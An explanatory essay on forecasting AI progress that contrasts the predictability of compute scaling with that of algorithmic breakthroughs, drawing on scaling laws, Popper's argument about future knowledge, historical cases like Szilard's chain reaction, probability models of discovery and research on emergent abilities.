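# Why algorithmic breakthroughs in AI are harder to predict than progress from scale

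## What separates an algorithmic advance from one driven by scale?

AI systems improve for two broad reasons. In scale-driven progress, developers run an existing method with more computing power, more data or a larger model. In an algorithmic advance, someone changes the method, and the new one gets more out of the same resources or does something that extra resources alone had not made possible. Algorithmic advances look harder to predict because they depend on ideas no one has had yet, whereas anyone can count chips, power stations and budgets years ahead. How far this contrast holds depends first on whether the two kinds of progress can be separated, which is possible in a formula but only partly possible in practice.

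### What training involves

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are called parameters, or weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. The first stage for a language model, pre-training, is very expensive. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the average error, called the loss, gradually falls. In post-training, developers adapt the network for use, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and the parameters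 change to make such answers more likely.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for pre-training is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, close to a million times as much.

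A low loss means that the model predicts text well, which is not quite what its users care about, so researchers also score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. One benchmark, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

A network's architecture is the way its parts are connected, and two architectures matter for the history of language models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard choice until about 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory of fixed size. At each step, learned filters determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. A word from several hundred tokens back can influence the output only if some trace of it remains after every update since. LSTMs are also slow to train, because each step depends on the result of the one before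 it. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no running memory. Its attention mechanism compares each token directly with the earlier ones and weights them by relevance. In training, it can process all the positions in a passage at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Most leading general-purpose models now use it.

### Along one curve, or onto another

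When researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes, the loss tends to fall along a regular curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute (the same form works with model size or data in place of compute). L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. The constant A sets how far the curve sits above L∞, and the exponent α sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, L − L∞ is a straight line with slope −α.

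The exponent is small, about 0.048 for language in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly a tenth, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute. The paper reported similar curves for images, video and mathematics problems. For language, even the largest models of the time did not yield a meaningful estimate of L∞, so these figures apply to the whole loss and not to the part above a floor. The formula summarizes experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local model whose slope can change from one regime to another.

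Scale-driven progress raises C in the formula while A and α stay fixed, so the developer moves along one curve, whereas an algorithmic advance changes A or α and puts the developer on a different curve.

Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to measure how much a new method improves on an old one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the performance of models trained by each method with the same compute, C, then estimates the compute, C′, that the old method would have needed to match the new one. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

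Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI and their results, explains in its newsletter. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as last year and also adopts a method three times as efficient. The new model has twelve times the effective compute, so it should perform about as well as last year's method would have with twelve times last year's compute.

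Small improvements in method can look large when measured in equivalent compute. If a new method lowers only the constant, from A to A′, setting the two curves equal gives a compute gain of (A/A′)^(1/α) at every budget. With α at 0.05, the exponent 1/α is 20, so a 5% cut in A is equivalent to 2.8 times the compute. If the new method raises α instead, the gain grows with the budget, so the advance is scale-dependent and no single number describes it.

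The move from LSTMs to Transformers appears to have been an advance whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and found the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient error threshold and 29 times at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach. A method's value can therefore go unnoticed until someone uses it at a large enough scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites multi-query attention, a variant of attention that saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, for which memory was hardly a concern, and its benefit became clear only as models grew.

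The compute-equivalent gain from a technique also depends on the benchmark. The survey by Davidson and colleagues included the fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human demonstrations and preferences. This fine-tuning had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. More compute tends to improve performance on nearly all tasks, so a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as training with five times the compute.

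### Four advances, two of them hard to place

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is one of the clearest examples of progress from scale. It had much the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but 175 billion parameters instead of the full GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Scaling up doesn't always bring such large gains. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's scaled-up model of February 2025, disappointed many observers, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer. GPT-5 then beat it on a range of benchmarks, probably with less training compute, so the improvement came from something other than the size of the training run.

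The Transformer was an algorithmic advance. No amount of spending on LSTMs would have turned them into Transformers, though much of the Transformer's benefit came later, as budgets grew.

Filtered training data is hard to classify as either an algorithmic advance or scale. Language models learn from web text, most of it poor, and developers have become far better at choosing what to keep. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared a 2019 dataset, built from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with a 2025 dataset whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. They trained small models using various combinations of these datasets and published recipes for building and training the network, one from each year in between. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, seven orders of magnitude below the largest runs, the better data helped as much as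 multiplying compute by 12.0, and the better recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

Whether a better filter for training data counts as an algorithmic advance depends on the definition. A strict definition, more capability from the same compute *and the same data*, excludes it, and the filter leaves the network and the training rule unchanged. But the filter is itself an algorithm that someone had to devise, and it yields more capability from a given amount of compute, just as a new architecture would. Epoch AI counts data improvements as "software progress" and concedes that the usual label, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, puts data in a separate category. A quoted rate of algorithmic progress therefore may or may not include gains from filtering.

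The same experiment also shows that progress from scale can depend on algorithmic changes. Patel and Han argue that many changes to the model mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory. Such a change may have a compute-equivalent gain close to 1 at any budget the old method could handle, even though the next increase in scale can't happen without it.

Reasoning models are even harder to classify. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. It generates intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and may try several approaches. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. Ho and Berg estimated the gain from this innovation in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve from training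 compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's conventional GPT models, used it to estimate the compute such a model would have needed to match o1, and divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond and on the order of 10 across three science and mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

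The new training looks like a textbook algorithmic advance, but part of the improvement comes from extra computation on every answer, which is scale applied during use instead of in training. Ho and Berg compared two of Anthropic's Claude models and estimated that the new training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally, and that the longer reasoning made outputs 10 to 20 times longer. The even split is shaky because it assumes that the later Claude model was the earlier one plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed in those terms.

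Even the training half depended partly on how capable language models had already become. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, and a weak model facing a hard problem may never produce one. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls the success of reinforcement learning substantially a breakthrough in data, because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Some analysts decline to measure the advance as a whole in terms of efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues exclude it from their accounting, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it among changes that are "not really quantifiable". That seems too strict for mathematics, where the improvement was large and easy to measure,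 but about right for creative writing, where Ho and Berg saw hardly any improvement.

For prediction, a rougher test is more useful than the labels "algorithmic" and "scale". The test is whether a developer could have gotten the result just by spending more on what it already knew how to do. GPT-3 passes this test. The Transformer and the first working recipe for a reasoning model fail it, but a second reasoning model with ten times the reinforcement learning mostly passes. For data, buying more text from experts passes, while inventing a better filter does not.

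### What can go on a schedule

A forecaster can try to project anything that passes that test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs would be roughly 3,000 times larger if this pace continued until 2030. The report considers this technically feasible, based on studies of chip production, energy and investment, and cites announced spending plans of $65 billion at Meta and $500 billion at OpenAI. Experts disagree about whether the growth will last, but they can debate particular factories and power supplies, and check every year whether construction is on schedule.

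Forecasters can project the growth of compute from plans and supply, but a method nobody has found has no visible schedule. The claim that algorithmic breakthroughs are harder to predict is about this difference. The core of the opposing view is that discoveries arrive steadily enough to forecast from a trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts past gains in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two- to sixfold a year, and a forecaster can extend that rate. But the average rate doesn't show which method will come next, or when a particular weakness of present systems will be overcome.

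## Why is the date of a discovery hard to predict even in principle?

A forecast of a discovery can concern its content (what someone will find), its date, or its size (how much it will change once people can use it). People who argue that discoveries are unpredictable tend to start from content and draw conclusions about all three. The best-known philosophical argument does show something about content, but it doesn't rule out forecasting dates. Dates are hard to predict because, before a discovery, hardly anyone can tell how much work remains.

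### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the argument about content in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, his name for theories that claim to foretell the course of history from laws or trends, Marxism above all. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in three steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore, no such method can predict the future course of history, and historicism fails. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Popper supports by saying that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not have accounted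 for what people later learned about growing food.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with an example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has just invented it by describing it. A passage quoted in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* (2023), a blog post by the philosopher Veli Virmajoki, shows that MacIntyre limited the claim to discoveries that consist in working out a radically new concept.

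Virmajoki also describes a version of the argument for cases where the concept already exists. If a theory implies a surprising effect, scientists who don't yet believe in the effect can't have enough reason to trust the theory, and once they have observed the effect, there is nothing left to predict. This seems too strong, because a forecast doesn't have to be knowledge, and partial confidence in a theory is enough to make one. In 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated an unseen planet would be, and found Neptune the same night.

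Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that much of what people will know in the future cannot be foreseen today, with facts about the past as the main exception. New science often needs new concepts, so earlier scientists could not even have asked its questions. Aristotle, for example, could not have understood modern genetics. It is still easier to predict that a discovery will come than to predict what it will be, because a less detailed forecast is more likely to be right. Someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet high can be nearly certain that it is between 15 and 35 feet, but much less certain that it is between 24 and 26. Similarly, it is very safe to forecast that someone will find a better way to train language models within ten years, but that forecast is almost useless. A forecast that, before the end of 2028, someone will find a way for a model to learn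 permanently from every conversation would be useful, but it could easily be wrong.

### What the argument leaves open

Popper and MacIntyre give good reason to think that nobody can describe the design of a radically new invention in advance, but a forecaster can still describe what it will do. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. Similarly, someone in 2014 could have predicted, with a date or a probability, that researchers would find an architecture that handled long passages better than the LSTM, without being able to sketch the Transformer. Forecasting a rate requires even less knowledge. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in any of them.

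Conversely, knowing what a discovery will be does little to help predict when it will be made. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637. Every mathematician who worked on it afterwards knew exactly what a proof had to establish, but none could have worked out from the statement of the problem how much longer a proof would take. Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994.

The size of the gain can remain unknown even after a discovery, as it did with the Transformer, whose advantage over earlier designs seems to have grown with training compute. A forecaster who had guessed the design and the year would still have had most of the forecasting left to do, because they would not have known how large that advantage would become.

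Popper conceded part of this. McDonough notes that Popper exempted some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A broader criticism, made in the Mises Wire essay, is that Popper's crucial premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. It doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can say today what scientists will come to accept. The essay's analogy is a professor who announces that his students won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question while not knowing it. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

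This objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic, but it offers much less help in forecasting discoveries. The critic who raised it readily bets that the future holds a great deal that nobody anticipates, because the past did. Unpredictability then becomes a generalisation from history. This is a weaker claim than Popper wanted, but it is more useful here because historians can count surprises and compare fields.

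Herbert Marcuse raised a different objection when he reviewed the book in *Partisan Review* (1959). He argued that knowledge changes history only once people accept it, and that they accept it when it fits their society's needs and capabilities, which appear as observable trends. Marcuse was writing about history in general, but his point fits part of the record of AI fairly well. Anyone could watch the growth in budgets that brought out the Transformer's value, though his objection doesn't apply to the years before the Transformer existed.

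Virmajoki objects that the argument focuses on exact results, when people planning research often need to know something else. Governments pay for expensive fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they can judge in advance whether the experiments are good enough to answer that question. In a related article, *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (2023), he proposes mapping many possible futures of science and preparing for the significant ones, including some that are unlikely. That is sensible advice for a funding body, though a planner with a limited budget will still want to know roughly how likely each future is and how soon it might come.

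### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was irritated. By his own later account, he was out walking and had stopped at a traffic light when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, carries no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more, and the energy would multiply without further effort from the experimenter.

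Rutherford's judgement was reasonable for the methods he knew. Physicists split atoms by bombarding them with particles, nearly all of which missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. More bombardment would not have helped. Szilard's idea changed the method, and nobody could have predicted it from data on the efficiency of bombardment.

When Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know which element would sustain one, or whether any would. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence that uranium splits, in experiments meant to produce something else. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power therefore came days or weeks before Szilard's idea, five years before the discovery that made it workable, and nine years before a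 working reactor. A forecaster has to say which of these events the date refers to. The same ambiguity affects AI, where a published idea, a method that works and a system that people use can be years apart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early writer on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses Rutherford alongside two people who misjudged their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he built a reactor in which it did.

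Yudkowsky claims that such dismissals are weak evidence either way about whether an invention is near. Not knowing how to do something feels the same fifty years before its invention as it does two years before, and the signs that look obvious in a history book were mixed at the time with many others that led nowhere. He adds that the date depends on the best-informed people in a field, while nearly everyone who offers a forecast has average knowledge. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. He suggests that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week more or less anything that the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier, so the work something takes now is a poor guide to the work it will take later.

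At a conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named Winograd schemas, sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60%, and the panellist felt confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years. A result of about 70% appeared within months. Yudkowsky grants that the forecast had not yet failed, but the margin was much smaller than the panellist had probably expected.

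The historical cases are weak evidence about forecasting in general, because Yudkowsky picked ones where the experts were wrong. A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter (2017) objected that AI had the opposite record, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky's answer, in effect, is that both kinds of error support him, because people said "fifty years" when it was true as well as when it was false. That defends his claim about people's state of mind, but it doesn't tell a forecaster how often a breakthrough is close when the experts see no way forward. Fermi's estimate also seems less foolish given that it left a 10% chance of success, since things with a 10% chance happen fairly often.

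A commenter on the essay, who thinks AGI is probably further off than Yudkowsky does, makes a related criticism that the argument is not "probabilistic enough". The commenter accepts that a laboratory might already have made an advance that outsiders haven't heard about, but rightly points out that seeing no sign of a breakthrough is still weak evidence that there hasn't been one. The question then becomes how wide the range of dates should be, rather than whether anyone can foresee a date. Yudkowsky himself accepts that timing can be usefully predicted over a year or two.

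### Waiting for a random arrival

Another commenter on the essay compares the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start, after ten failures, and just before the roll that succeeds. The roller makes no mistake in giving the same estimate each time, and can predict in advance that it will stay at 20 but can't do anything about it.

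The same reasoning works in continuous time. Suppose that a field has made three major advances in 13 years and that they arrived independently of one another, at a constant average rate λ. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The count is only illustrative, and two historians of AI would probably not agree on which advances to include. The estimated rate is 3/13, or 0.23 a year, and the chance of waiting longer than t years for the next advance is

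P(T > t) = e^(−λt)

The mean wait is 1/λ, or 4.3 years, but it is a poor predictor of any particular wait. Half of waits are shorter than 3 years, one in ten is shorter than 0.5 years, and one in ten is longer than 10 years. The middle 80% therefore span a more than twentyfold range.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the rate, which is hard to estimate from three events. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.048 to 0.67 advances a year, so the mean wait could be anywhere from 1.5 to 21 years. One standard Bayesian calculation accounts for both uncertainty about the rate and the randomness of the wait by averaging over the possible rates, using a prior proportional to 1/λ. This widens the middle 80% of waits to between 0.5 and 15 years.

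Because the rate is uncertain, a forecaster who keeps updating the estimate will also predict a longer wait the longer no advance occurs. If four more years pass without one, the count becomes three in 17 years and the estimated mean wait rises from 4.3 to 5.7 years. The estimate is therefore most pessimistic just before the breakthrough. Wilbur Wright's prediction of fifty years may partly reflect this effect, since he made it after a disappointing season of glider trials.

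Research differs from rolling a die because a discovery may require several intermediate results. If observers can recognise each one as it arrives, they can shorten their estimates of the time remaining, which improves the forecast. Yudkowsky would accept that discoveries require intermediate results but deny that observers can recognise them, because nobody knows beforehand which results they are. Much of the disagreement about whether breakthroughs come with warning is over this second point. The answer probably varies by field. A team building a larger telescope can list the remaining steps, but before 1938 nobody could have listed uranium fission as a step towards a reactor.

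The date is easier to predict when a goal needs only more compute than when it depends on a random advance. Suppose a known method would reach some target with 1,000 times the compute that developers use today. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is ln(1,000)/ln(g) years. That is 6.3 years at threefold growth, 5.0 at fourfold and 4.3 at fivefold, which is close to the recent pace for the largest training runs. The predicted date therefore changes by only two years between threefold and fivefold growth.

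The forecaster can also be badly wrong about the target and still be close on the date. If the forecast is 1,000 times today's compute and the true requirement is 100 or 10,000 times, the date moves by only 1.7 years at fourfold annual growth, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten quickly. By contrast, a tenfold error in the rate of discovery changes a mean wait of 4.3 years to 43 years or five months. This comparison favors compute in one respect, because it assumes that scaling up the same method will eventually reach the target. When people argue about a capability gap (something people do well and present systems do badly), they usually disagree about that assumption.

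### Many small steps or a few large ones

Unpredictable events can still add up to a predictable total. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it has a good idea of how many will. Whether algorithmic progress behaves like this depends largely on how many separate advances it consists of.

Under the random-arrival model, if a forecaster expects n advances over some period, the actual number has a standard deviation of √n. If the advances are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of total progress is 1/√n of its expected value, which is 10% for 100 expected advances and 71% for two.

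These percentages apply to the number of advances, but the gains from advances multiply, so total progress varies by more than the percentages. Two fields might both expect a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000 over a decade, one from 100 advances that each improve efficiency by about 7%, and the other from two advances that each multiply it by about 32. In the first field, a decade one standard deviation below average has 90 advances and a gain of about 500, while a decade equally far above average has 110 and a gain of about 2,000. In the second field, there is a 14% chance of no advances and therefore no gain, a 27% chance of exactly one advance, for a gain of 32, and a 14% chance of four or more, for a gain of at least a million.

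This piece of theory best supports the opposing view, that algorithmic progress is steady enough to extend as a trend. Even if Popper is right that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, the overall progress of a field with 100 small advances a decade would still be easy to forecast.

But the theory depends on the steps being independent, and advances in one field seldom are. Many refinements to the Transformer, for example, would have had no value without it. Suppose that 100 steps each contribute an uncertain amount whose standard deviation equals its average, and that any two of them have a correlation of just 0.1. The relative spread of the total is then 33% instead of 10%, about the same as for nine independent steps. Unequal steps also widen the spread, and some measurements suggest that a few advances account for much of the past gain in efficiency. A long list of published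 improvements can therefore make progress look more diversified than it is.

Fixing a particular weakness may require one specific idea. Even if 100 ideas together produce smooth progress, we can't use that trend to predict when that one idea will arrive, because averaging over the other 99 doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its date.

### Setting a rate with no past success

The calculations so far needed at least a few past advances to count, and an event that has never happened, such as the first AGI, provides none. Tom Davidson proposed a way to set a rate for such an event in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

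The starting point is a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Applied to research, it treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If all chances between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at the outset, the probability that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(n + 2). The rule therefore gives a 50% chance of success in a field's first year, which is absurd for an ambitious technology.

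Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure and replaces the starting probability. If p₁ is the chance of success on the first trial, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (1/p₁ + n)

To choose p₁, Davidson looks at reference classes, groups of comparable cases such as notable mathematical conjectures and technologies that transformed work and society. He asks how often such things succeed in a year and settles on between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for AGI, with 1 in 300 near the centre. The priors are "semi-informative" because he bases them on this general background and deliberately leaves out specific evidence, such as what current systems can do. He meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted in light of other evidence.

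The choice of p₁ largely determines the answer. For a goal that researchers have pursued for 50 years without success, the formula gives the following chances.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.67% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.29% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.9% |

Fifty years of failure barely change the estimates in the lower rows. At a starting value of 1 in 300, they reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 350. The choice of starting year also matters little at that value. Counting 20 failed years instead of 50 raises the chance over the next decade from 2.8% to 3.0%. Under Laplace's rule, the same change doubles it from 16% to 32%.

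The forecast depends more on the definition of a trial. If each calendar year is a trial, a decade with a few hundred researchers counts as much as a decade with a hundred thousand. Davidson also considers defining trials by research effort or by compute. If the number of researchers doubles every ten years, the next decade contains about as much research as the previous five combined. Counting trials by research effort therefore puts many more of them ahead of us than counting by calendar year, which raises the forecast. Combining several definitions, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with results ranging from 1% to 18% for plausible inputs.

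That range is wide, but it improves on "nobody can know", and it shows how someone can assign a probability to a date without any idea what the discovery will be. In a passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Popper objected that watching a single unique process does not help anyone foresee how it will develop, and that the most careful study of one caterpillar would not let an observer predict the butterfly. Davidson's method avoids this problem by borrowing a rate from other processes. That is its weak point, because the forecast is only as good as the case for thinking that building AGI resembles proving an old conjecture or developing an earlier technology, and the formula provides no test of that resemblance.

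## How predictable is the progress that comes from scale?

Whether breakthroughs are harder to predict than progress from scale depends partly on how predictable that progress is. Developers can forecast a large model's loss very accurately, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do, or how fast compute will grow beyond the next few years.

### Forecasting the loss

To forecast the loss of a large training run, a developer trains a series of small models with the same recipe, giving each one more compute than the last. The developer then fits a scaling law to their losses and uses it to predict the loss at the compute planned for the large run. The recipe has to include rules for adjusting settings as models grow, because a badly tuned large model will have a higher loss than the scaling law predicts.

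OpenAI did this for GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the law as L(C) = aC^b + c, which is the formula introduced earlier with different letters. OpenAI fitted it to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction, though OpenAI published only a chart, with no error figure.

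OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended. They were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

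The report's example of a capability that remained hard to predict is a task called Hindsight Neglect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its expected value. In the examples that come with the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, but in the question itself a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model that has learned to go by the outcome therefore gives the wrong answer. GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend in which models did worse on this task as they grew. Anyone extending that trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4.

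An open project has since repeated the main result, which helps because a company's own account of a test on its private code is not ideal evidence. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for one model in the Delphi series, reports that a forecast the team registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest Delphi model. Training that model took 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the compute used for the forecast.

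Forecasters can still be too confident in a fitted curve. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extrapolate to more compute. Researchers have also had to correct the scaling laws, as in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla work changed the recommended balance between model size and data.

### What the loss leaves open

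The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any one skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00025. If the average is around 2, that is a change of about 0.01%, far smaller than the error in even a forecast as accurate as Marin's. Two models could therefore have practically the same loss when only one has the skill.

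*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A model might raise its probability for the right answer from 30% to 40% and still go from right to wrong, if its probability for one of the other options rises from 25% to 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change too.

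Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task performance changes as the loss falls. They found that performance closely fit a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP, so someone who had seen the jump in GPT-3 would have expected it too early in LaMDA.

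More compute can fix a weakness that seems to call for a new method. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training objective, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3.

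Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps result from the researchers' choice of score. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Average steps correct out of ten | Chance that all ten succeed |
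|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, it gets an average of 9.5 steps right out of 10 instead of 8, but its score on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. Small test sets make the jump look sharper. On 100 such tasks, a model that gets half the steps right has a 91% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model with no ability. These figures assume that the steps are independent. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that this isn't true of real tasks, but the approximation gives curves much like the published ones.

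"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance improved smoothly with size when nearly correct answers got partial credit. With the strict score and more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, neither of which gives partial credit.

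Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was improving while the scores were still flat. But they pointed out that this improvement didn't let anyone predict the scale at which the scores would rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that emergence disappears under better measurement, and considers one of the thresholds in the BIG-Bench analysis too strict. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring can create false jumps but reports abrupt changes in small models even without such scores.

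Schaeffer and his co-authors are probably right about most of the published jumps. That helps forecasters less than it might seem, because users often need the whole task done, and a program with one fatal error is no use to them. In those cases forecasters should predict the all-or-nothing score, which magnifies any error in their estimate of success per step. On a ten-step task, a forecaster who expects 90% success per step when the true rate is 95% will predict a score of 35% and see 60%.

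### Benchmark scores from small runs

Recent attempts to forecast scores directly have had mixed results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a predictable curve in training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Predicting later scores this way is easier than forecasting a skill that no small model has, because the network's input includes how accuracy has changed so far.

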